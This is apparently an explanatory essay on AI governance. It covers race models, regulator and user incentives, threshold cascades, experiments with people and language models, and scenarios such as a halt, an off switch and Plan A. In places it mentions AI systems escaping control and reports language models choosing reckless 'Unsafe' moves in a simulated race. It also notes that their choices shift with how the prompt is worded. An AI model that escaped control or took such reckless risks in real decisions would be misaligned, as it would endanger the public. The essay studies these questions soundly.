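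Above 78%, developers learn to take precautions on their own, so regulation is unnecessary. Between 33% and 78%, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all developers would gain if all took precautions, but copying leads them to race, so a rule that enforces precautions helps. Below 33%, developers as a group gain from racing, and the same rule does harm by lowering their payoffs.

The lower boundary depends on the high value that Han and colleagues give to speed. They average payoffs over the length of the race, so a prize that arrives in two years instead of three is worth 50% more. With Gan's discount of 0.25% a month, a prize that arrives a year earlier is worth only about 3% more. If racing still guaranteed victory over a careful rival, the dilemma zone would then run from about 3% to 68%. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' payoffs as welfare. If a setback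 harmed the public as well, regulation would be worthwhile at even lower risks.

Adding developers also widens the dilemma zone when the prize is near. One racing developer is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones, and at least one is more likely to race when there are more developers. With enough developers, the zone in which they learn to be careful by themselves disappears.

### When monitoring does harm

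If the prize is distant, monitoring matters more than speed. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of a setback. Without monitoring, two racing developers each earn 1.6 per step and two careful ones each earn 1, and developers who copy more successful ones end up racing. If inspectors expose racing developers half the time, two racing developers still earn 1.2 each. But against an opponent equally likely to race or take precautions, racing earns 1.08 and taking precautions earns 1.4, so the population becomes careful. Each developer then earns 1, less than when they all raced, with or without monitoring.

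Whether this counts as harm again depends on who else a setback would hurt. The result about penalties depends less on that judgement. The penalty in this model is the loss of one step's income, at most 4. This strongly deters developers who rely on income from their products, but it is a weak deterrent when each step towards the prize is worth 100. A fine tied to product sales may therefore deter developers less as they come to believe that the prize is close.

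### Unequal networks

In Han's model every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same race on networks where developers compete with and copy only their neighbours. A regular grid, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, gives almost the same results. Racing is much rarer in the dilemma zone on a scale-free network, in which a few developers have very many links and most have few, but regulation is still needed when the prize is near.

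The payoffs above suggest why hubs matter. A hub with 20 neighbours and a 50% chance of a setback earns 20 × 1.5 = 30 if it races while its neighbours are careful. Its success leads its neighbours to copy it, and once they all race it earns only 20 × 0.75 = 15. A careful hub with careful neighbours earns a steady 20, so its neighbours go on copying it. This effect depends on adding up payoffs across neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the networks behaved much like the regular grid.

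The researchers then made some developers permanently careful, starting with the best connected, the hubs. When the prize was distant, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, made everyone careful in most runs, even where racing would have been better for the group. When the prize was near, converting the hubs made the population much safer, but converting too few did not, even when the researchers also gave them extra funds.

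This would be a tipping intervention on very few actors. However, the simulated populations have about 1,000 members, while the frontier in 2026 is a handful of developers, nearly all competing with one another. That is closer to Han's original model, in which no one gains special influence by being well connected. The network results may fit the many firms that build products on frontier models better than the companies that train them.

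### Regulators who do not enforce

A rule helps only if someone enforces it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators, in which members copy the most successful members of their own population. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI, for example through a tax on sales.

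In the basic version, regulators that enforce the rules get the same funding as idle ones but also have to pay for enforcement. Regulators therefore come to copy the idle ones, however large the fine for unsafe developers, and developers stop spending on safety. Users then keep adopting AI if unsafe systems still benefit them, and abandon it if those systems do them net harm.

One remedy is to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. If users keep adopting AI anyway, this produces a cycle. Unsafe developers make enforcement profitable, so regulators start to enforce and developers start to comply. Regulators then have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns.

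Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, find the same weakness in a proposed market of private regulators, whom AI companies would have to hire. In their model, a capable regulator spends 1 more than an incompetent one and detects unsafe work 60% of the time. If the government pays a bounty of 2 per catch, a capable regulator makes 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 while companies are unsafe. Once companies learn to work safely whenever a capable regulator is watching, it catches nothing and loses 1, so it does better to become incompetent.

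Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they miss unsafe work. With a payment of 1.2, a capable regulator makes 0.2 even when its clients comply and there is nothing to catch, while an incompetent one whose clients cut corners makes nothing. In their simulations this makes companies much safer, but some regulators still grow complacent after long periods of good behaviour. The government must also be able to discover what the regulators missed, which may be as hard as regulating the companies directly.

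Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy relies on users. Suppose each user either adopts AI only where the regulator has a good record or never adopts it. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a regulator does better by enforcing once more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt conditionally, even if every developer already complies. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses money even when all users adopt, and safe development does not last.

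Discerning users therefore tip the system in this model if enforcement is cheap, but they may only reduce adoption if it is expensive. The mechanism also works only if regulators' income depends on public trust. An agency with a fixed budget would lose no income by doing nothing, unless public distrust influenced the politicians who set that budget.

### When users discipline developers

Users can also check developers themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers, and treats trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every time and leave if the system is unsafe. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

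With the paper's numbers, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user who adopts, which is 4 minus a safety cost of 0.5. An unsafe developer avoids that cost but pays a fine of 0.1, so it earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 per round from that user. If every user adopts at first, a developer earns more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check.

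This share is surprisingly small, but it is hard to sustain. Each check has a cost to the user, so once developers are safe, users who never check do best. Others copy them until too few users are checking, and unsafe development becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues' simulations follow this pattern. When the cost of a check is low, developers become and stay safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, developers exploit users' inattention, and users then give up on AI altogether.

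A fine larger than the cost of safety (0.5 in this model) makes safe development stable even if nobody checks. But if unsafe systems harm their users, a market with no users and no precautions is also stable, however large the fine, because developers without customers pay no fines and have no reason to spend money on safety. Easier checking helps the population reach safe development instead. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend both strong penalties and measures that make checking easier, such as accessible audits and standard documentation.

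This may apply poorly to catastrophic risk. Users can notice that an AI model gives bad advice, but cannot easily notice that its developer is training a dangerous successor. They also benefit from a useful model even if its development puts everyone else at risk. In the evolutionary model's terms, unsafe AI then benefits the individual user. If the fine is also smaller than the cost of safety, the stable outcome is that everybody uses unsafe systems.

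Journalists and commentators could do some of the checking on developers. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add them to the model as a fourth population that can either investigate or guess. In that version, if they report accurately, users avoid unsafe products and developers become safe without formal regulation.

But commentators also respond to incentives. Suppose that a guess is wrong half the time, a correct report earns 5 in reputation and a wrong one loses 1. If investigating prevents these errors, it improves a commentator's expected result by 0.5 × (5 + 1) = 3. Commentators then investigate if it costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds that media coverage fails to make developers safe if the information is unreliable or following it costs users too much. Investigating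 a frontier developer's unreleased models is expensive, and often impossible without inside sources.

### How much depends on the way people learn

These models show how a measure can defeat itself or need another one to work. They do not forecast outcomes, partly because the results depend on how fast people learn, which nobody has measured for AI users or developers. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own experience instead of copying others, and compared two kinds of learners under the same payoffs. With slow learners who often experimented, 56% of developers still took precautions when a check cost 2. With learners four times as fast who experimented less, none did once a check cost 1.5.

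Imitation may also describe frontier companies poorly. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan further ahead than small ones and copy their peers less, though they consider evolutionary models a useful first approximation. Researchers have begun to test some of the models' predictions in experiments with people and language models.

### Five properties of complex systems

Evolutionary models are one kind of complex-systems model. A complex system has many parts whose interactions make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. Cities, financial markets and insect colonies are standard examples. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI models, and the economy and institutions around them, are also complex systems. Five properties of complex systems matter most for whether an intervention works.

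Feedback occurs when the result of a process influences that process. For example, AI-generated text ends up on the internet, where developers collect it to train later models, so errors can grow from one generation of models to the next. Feedback can also dampen a change, as in Alalawi and colleagues' cycle, where good behaviour by developers removes the regulators' reason to enforce it.

A threshold is a point beyond which a small additional change has a large effect, as when water freezes. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that resembled earlier models in design but was larger and could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Limits on the size of models may therefore matter little at one scale and a great deal at another, and nobody knows in advance where the change will come.

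Emergence means that the whole has properties that none of its parts has. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that discrimination can arise from the way a model, its data, an institution's incentives and its users interact, even if none of them is a problem on its own. A race can also be emergent. In the Chicago model, every firm races although each would prefer that nobody build AGI.

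Path dependence means that early events limit later options. For example, no later rule can undo the release of open weights. Markets can also settle into a state that is hard to leave, such as the one in Bashir and colleagues' model where users have given up on AI and developers have given up on safety.

Policy resistance occurs when people adapt to a measure in ways that cancel its effect. Paz expects companies to split up or relabel their systems to avoid the "high-risk" categories in laws such as the EU's AI Act, so that formal compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. The effect is milder in Gan's model, where developers respond to more productive safety research by racing faster and lose part of the benefit.

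Policy resistance is a strong reason to doubt that any measure is sufficient, but it does not rule out tipping interventions. It is hard to know beforehand whether people will cooperate with a measure or find a way around it.

Evidence from other complex systems can make such responses easier to anticipate, but it may not apply to AI. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws on data about students who drop out of engineering programmes. A rigid curriculum can turn one missed course into a delay of years, and support for individual students often achieves less than universities expect. Paz argues that AI regulation works the same way, but concedes that AI governance lacks comparable data.

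### When to regulate, how and on what evidence

Kolt and colleagues derive three principles for regulators, the first of which is to be able to act early and on a large scale. If harm spreads from one system to the next, waiting for complete information may mean acting too late. Closing a border against a pandemic, for instance, works better before the disease arrives, although officials know less about it then. Regulators must also be able to act across all the institutions that use a faulty system, which may require automated oversight because people cannot check that many systems by hand.

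The second principle is to keep rules adaptable. Kolt and colleagues compared four frameworks from China, the European Union and the United States, and found that all of them can be amended or replaced. None states what new information should lead to a change. The researchers think this omission can be an advantage, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every case, but it also leaves a lot to the discretion of whoever is in power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

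Their third principle is that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete findings, such as interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The reason is that damage can grow faster than the cost of a safeguard. Suppose a fault does damage worth 1 this month and the damage doubles every month. If regulators wait six months for a full study, the monthly damage grows to 64. An extra safeguard that costs 2 a month would cost 12 over the same period.

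The argument holds only for harms that spread in this way. If the damage stays at 1 a month, the same safeguard costs twice as much as it saves. Kolt and colleagues recognise this, and advise regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power grids or financial markets. They do not give a numerical trigger, and say researchers still have to work out the thresholds for particular settings. Their principles would make many interventions more effective, but do not identify a decisive one.

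### Leverage points

In a 1999 essay, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows argued that some interventions matter far more than others. She ranked twelve "leverage points", places where a small change can shift a whole system. She put numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards near the bottom, feedback loops and information flows in the middle, and the system's rules and goals above them. She put the beliefs from which the goals arise at the top.

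Applied to AI, this ranking would put the size of a fine near the bottom. Letting developers see one another's progress would rank higher, and changing who gets the prize higher still. The belief that countries are in a race would rank near the top. Results from some of the models match parts of this order. In Gan's model, for example, removing the link between speed and the prize lowers the risk far more than a large increase in safety spending does.

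But Meadows drew the ranking from her experience of modelling systems, not from a systematic comparison of interventions, and she presented it as tentative. It also has exceptions. In Bashir and colleagues' model, raising the fine from 0.4 to 0.6 makes safe development stable, because the fine then exceeds the cost of safety. Meadows allowed for this, noting that a number can matter a great deal when it passes a critical value. The ranking is therefore a useful list of places to look, but a government cannot use it to determine which intervention will be decisive. Meadows also expected systems to resist change most strongly at the points with the greatest leverage, so a high-ranking intervention may be the least feasible.

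### Ten developers and their thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's simple 1978 model of how riots start shows how much can depend on one person. The same reasoning applies to restraint among developers. Suppose there are ten developers, and each will restrain itself only if a certain number of others, its threshold, are already doing so.

Suppose ten developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with threshold 0 restrains itself unconditionally. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to follow, and the two of them are enough for the one with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten restrain themselves.

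Suppose the threshold of 1 rises to 2 and the others stay the same. The first developer still restrains itself, but all the others are waiting for at least two, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of restrained developers falls from ten to one. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the industry is responsible in one case and reckless in the other.

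The effect of an intervention changes just as sharply. In the second group, a law that binds one of the two developers with threshold 2 leads all ten to show restraint. If the thresholds were instead 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the same law applied to one of the developers with threshold 3 would leave only two developers restrained. Binding two of them would bring in all the rest. The same law can therefore tip the whole group or have almost no effect, depending on thresholds that nobody can observe.

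Restraint can also collapse. If the unconditional developer in the first group starts racing, the one with threshold 9 sees only eight others still restrained and starts racing too. The one with threshold 8 then sees only seven, and so on until everyone is racing. If the developer with threshold 5 starts racing instead, only the five with lower thresholds stay restrained.

A government that cannot see the thresholds can still estimate odds, if it is willing to assume something about them. Suppose that each developer's threshold is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, independently of the others, and that a law binds some developers whatever the rest do. The chance that all ten end up restrained is then:

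| Developers bound by law | Chance that all ten are restrained |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 88% |

On these assumptions, each additional developer the law binds helps on average, although in any single case the law either sets off the full cascade or doesn't. But if every threshold lies between 5 and 9, binding up to four developers brings in nobody else.

Developers' own statements give some hints about their thresholds. The clause in OpenAI's safety framework about less careful competitors describes something like a threshold. If the leading developers are right that none of them can slow down alone, none has a threshold of 0, and no cascade will begin without a push from outside. But a company that wants a law to bind its rivals, or wants to excuse its own speed, has reason to exaggerate its threshold. A new investor, a stock market listing or a rival's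 successful launch could also change a company's threshold within weeks.

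## Experiments with people and language models

The game models assume that players work out their best move, and the evolutionary models assume that they copy successful strategies. Researchers have tested how people, and later language models, actually behave in a small race. Older experiments, designed with climate change in mind, include a disaster that a group can avert only together, which the race leaves out.

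### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. The expected length of a race was nine rounds.

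Whoever got further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for Unsafe than for Safe. At the end, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20% risk.

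These are the average points for players who stick to one option throughout:

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum of 10%, Unsafe is the dominant choice. With a maximum of 60% or 90%, the game is a trust dilemma, because each player does best by matching its rival's choice. A higher maximum should therefore make players more careful.

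Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered this hypothesis for the 60% and 90% groups. The results did not support it, as players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also preregistered the hypothesis that people's appetite for risk would predict their choices, but this failed too. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a large sum, and that choice was unrelated to how they raced. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, enough to rule out a large effect of the higher maximum but not a small one.

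The rules may be part of the explanation. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this carries a risk of about 7% and earns about 103 points on average under the 60% maximum, compared with 10% and 99 points under the 90% maximum. The higher maximum therefore hardly changes the average reward for winning narrowly. It hurts a player who plays Unsafe every round, but few people did that.

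The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. That comparison is weaker evidence because Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing the first results. They also ran the groups in different months, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other traits, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

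### What the players responded to

All the positive findings about what drove the players' choices are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed, and patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance.

The clearest pattern is copying. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. But some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would look like copying. In a different analysis that gave each pair its own baseline chance of choosing Unsafe, the 65% fell to about 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

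The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate suggested the opposite, with leaders taking more risk.

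If copying is real, it matters for the threshold model of ten developers, where one company's recklessness can lead all the others to abandon restraint. The experiment suggests that people react to a rival's conduct, and so that one actor's choice can change another's, but that a harsher private penalty may not. However, the penalty was already severe at 60% before it was raised to 90%, and the weak result at 10% leaves open whether introducing a penalty where there was none would work.

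At its standard settings, Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of this game predicts that Unsafe choices almost vanish at the 90% maximum. They could fit the model to the real players' behavior only by assuming that payoffs barely influence whom people copy. In that version, a player has about a 52% chance of copying someone who earned 10 points more, only slightly better than even.

### Language models in the same race

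In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on the first study. None of the seven was a leading model by December 2026, and several are small, cheap versions.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People were at 56%, and Google's three Gemini models were between 73% and 83%. The models also reacted to the maximum risk in different ways:

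| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, choosing Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33% therefore doesn't match how often it chose Unsafe in any of its races.

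GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but Pham and colleagues show that an average is a poor guide to whether a model can substitute for human volunteers. They sorted the opening rounds of 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. A simple program trained to identify players from their moves alone recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33% of the time, because people's play overlapped with that of several models.

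Attitude to risk also affected the models' play far more than people's. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive on a six-step scale from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% whatever their measured appetite for risk. A researcher who uses language models to simulate a race can therefore get almost any result by choosing the description. This sensitivity would also matter if a company or government took advice from such a model in a real race.

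It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven larger or newer models may do much better, but nobody has run the same test on them.

The study also ran the race with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Han and colleagues' evolutionary model predicts more racing with more developers. These results neither confirm nor refute that prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Pham and colleagues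 describe all their findings as exploratory.

### Averting a disaster together

In the race, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also hurt careful developers. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game with this kind of shared risk. Players receive money and decide over several rounds how much to put into a common fund, and each would like the others to pay. If the fund misses a target, everyone is likely to lose most or all of what they kept.

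*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk of loss is high. Language models seem to do badly at such games. In one test the review describes, the decisions of 35 open models were far from what was best for the group. In another, larger groups became selfish when strategies spread by imitating whatever earned most.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when nobody knows exactly where a danger begins. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own share, but neither was binding.

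If nine players each buy their fair share of 15 chips, the tenth can save €5 by leaving out the five expensive chips, but the group then misses the target and the tenth player loses €15. Buying the full share is better as long as the others do, as in a trust dilemma.

If the line could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, five more chips lower the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points. That is worth €0.75 to the player who buys them, and the ordinary benefit adds €0.25, but the chips cost €5. They are worth €10 to the group as a whole, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if everyone bought the chips but no one gains by buying them alone.

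The students behaved accordingly. When they knew where the line was, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the line was uncertain, disaster was inevitable in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four, and it struck all 20. These groups set higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. About four in five of their players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of players who knew the line bought at least as many as they had pledged.

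Even knowing where the line was did not guarantee success. Two of the 20 groups, which had 200 members in total, failed because one person in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

### How precisely people must know the line

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report the results:

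| Where the danger line could lie | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

The arithmetic above explains the cliff. If the range is *w* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. That reduction is worth 15/*w* euros to the buyer, who also gains the €0.05. Together these cover the €1 price of an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. A range of 20 is too wide, even though it is a fifth as wide as the original.

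Hurlstone and colleagues made the game more realistic by reducing the uncertainty partway through, as might happen if scientists detected early signs of danger. Groups of six played for ten rounds, with 40 Australian dollars per player, and lost 90% of their remaining money if their fund fell short of the line. Some groups knew the line was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

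Measured against a line of $120, 90% of groups that knew the line gave enough, compared with 70% of those with the narrow warning, 40% with the wide warning and 30% that never learned more. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the number of safe groups was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 needed to be certain of safety.

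### Red lines for AI

A red line in AI governance is a capability that developers or states agree never to reach, or an action they agree never to take, because going further would be too dangerous. The chip experiments suggest that the danger alone will not deter people from crossing such a line unless they know almost exactly where it is. Nobody knows this for AI, because capabilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and researchers disagree about which of them would let a system escape control.

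If the results carry over to AI, evidence about the threshold for a catastrophe may encourage cooperation more than evidence about its severity, at least among people who already accept that the loss would be severe. Better testing of models might then do little for cooperation until it could locate the threshold very precisely. Meanwhile, governments could behave like Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who set ambitious goals when the threshold was uncertain but promised less and contributed even less.

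Barrett and Dannenberg propose designing a treaty that makes joining worthwhile instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. Negotiators can set an exact limit even if they don't know where the natural threshold lies. One example is a cap on the computation used to train a model. A state that knew it would lose access to chips or markets if it broke the cap would face a definite loss. Under the three tests, such a limit could be tipping, but much of its effect would come from the penalty and the inspections.

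Even if states set an exact cap, they could set it too high, and every developer could then respect it and cause the disaster anyway. Recklessness is also harder to make up for in AI than in the chip game. A generous player can buy extra chips to make up for a stingy one, but one developer's caution cannot undo what a reckless developer has released.

Vague red lines may be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold. In their own experiment, the groups with the widest uncertainty gave about $101 on average, more than the $11 their model predicts for purely self-interested players.

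### How far the results carry

All these experiments used small sums. Players in the race earned a fixed £2 and at most £5 more, and Hurlstone's participants took home about $20. Nobody knows whether larger stakes would make players more or less cautious. A company with billions at risk would study the payoffs more closely than a volunteer with a two-minute limit on each decision, and might respond more to danger, but it would also stand to win far more. The players were individuals, mostly students or people recruited online, who finished within one session, whereas companies decide over years and through boards, staff and investors.

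The 90% maximum did not slow the race, but this is little evidence of how people would act if they risked a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Players who lost the race kept their points no matter how recklessly the winner had behaved, so players had no reason to fear a rival's accident and could not protect others by holding back.

The racers also could not talk to each other, and communication often helps in the collective games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer made the poor members of each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the rich paid nothing. When players then chose their own contributions, the rich went on paying much less. When players could announce what they intended to give, many more groups reached the target, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference. Even a minimal exchange of messages can help,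 as the title of *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* indicates. But the students with an uncertain danger line also exchanged pledges, and they broke most of them.

The players could not sign binding treaties, inspect rivals or fine cheaters. Based on their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, but they did not test any of these measures and list them for future experiments.

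## Scenarios, tabletop exercises and expert surveys

Researchers mostly rely on the judgement of informed people to estimate what treaties, inspections and penalties might do. These people write scenarios, act out crises or rate measures in surveys. They can weigh far more detail than a game-theoretic model includes, but they often borrow assumptions from one another, and nobody can yet check their conclusions against real outcomes.

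### Three strategies and two unknowns

Most plans for governing advanced AI follow one of three strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, whose aligned systems then help defend everyone against dangerous ones. In strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take control of the leading developers and race to build an aligned system before anyone else. In a global moratorium, states use chip controls and inspections to stop training above a certain level of capability until alignment research catches up.

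Which of these looks best depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker in any important task. One comparison of the three comes to roughly these conclusions:

| Time left | Alignment is easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
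| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |

Ordinary regulation has time to develop if there are decades to spare, but with only a few years, the pressure to race is too strong for gradual rules. If alignment is also very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody could control the result.

The table assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference. The analysts think cooperative development would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest, yet they favour a moratorium in the most dangerous cases.

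States will have to choose a strategy before they know how hard alignment is, so being able to change course is valuable. Cooperative development can gradually turn into a moratorium. A state that has raced for dominance will find it much harder to win back its rivals' trust. States could also lift a moratorium, but if chips had kept improving during it, AI might then advance very quickly.

Each strategy combines several measures. Even strategic advantage, the closest to Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead, requires a government to take over the developers, stay ahead, align its system and then turn its lead into lasting control.

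### An off switch and a halt

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compare four possible futures, and consider only one of them acceptable. They rate the risks as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
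| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In their preferred future, states first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI work on demand. They later use it to halt development until researchers have good reason to believe that resuming is safe, which could take decades. Separating the steps helps politically because governments can agree to build the switch while they still disagree about whether to use it.

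The researchers consider a halt necessary because they think every alternative carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. The world would still need a safe way to resume development, and a bad regime could still entrench itself.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, so the low risk ratings seem to describe a halt that states have already put in place. Counting the chance of failure could make a halt riskier to aim for than its rating suggests, and so change the ranking. As an invented example, suppose a working halt carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, but four in five attempts fail and leave a race with a 50% risk. Attempting a halt then carries a 41% risk (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50%), which is higher than that of a threat of sabotage that carries 30%.

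*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the idea of a halt more concrete with the full text of a treaty. It concedes that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

### Plan A

The most detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

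The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and the group estimates that they could find 98.5%. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor the other's work. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. For several years, AI systems at that level do alignment research inside guarded data centres.

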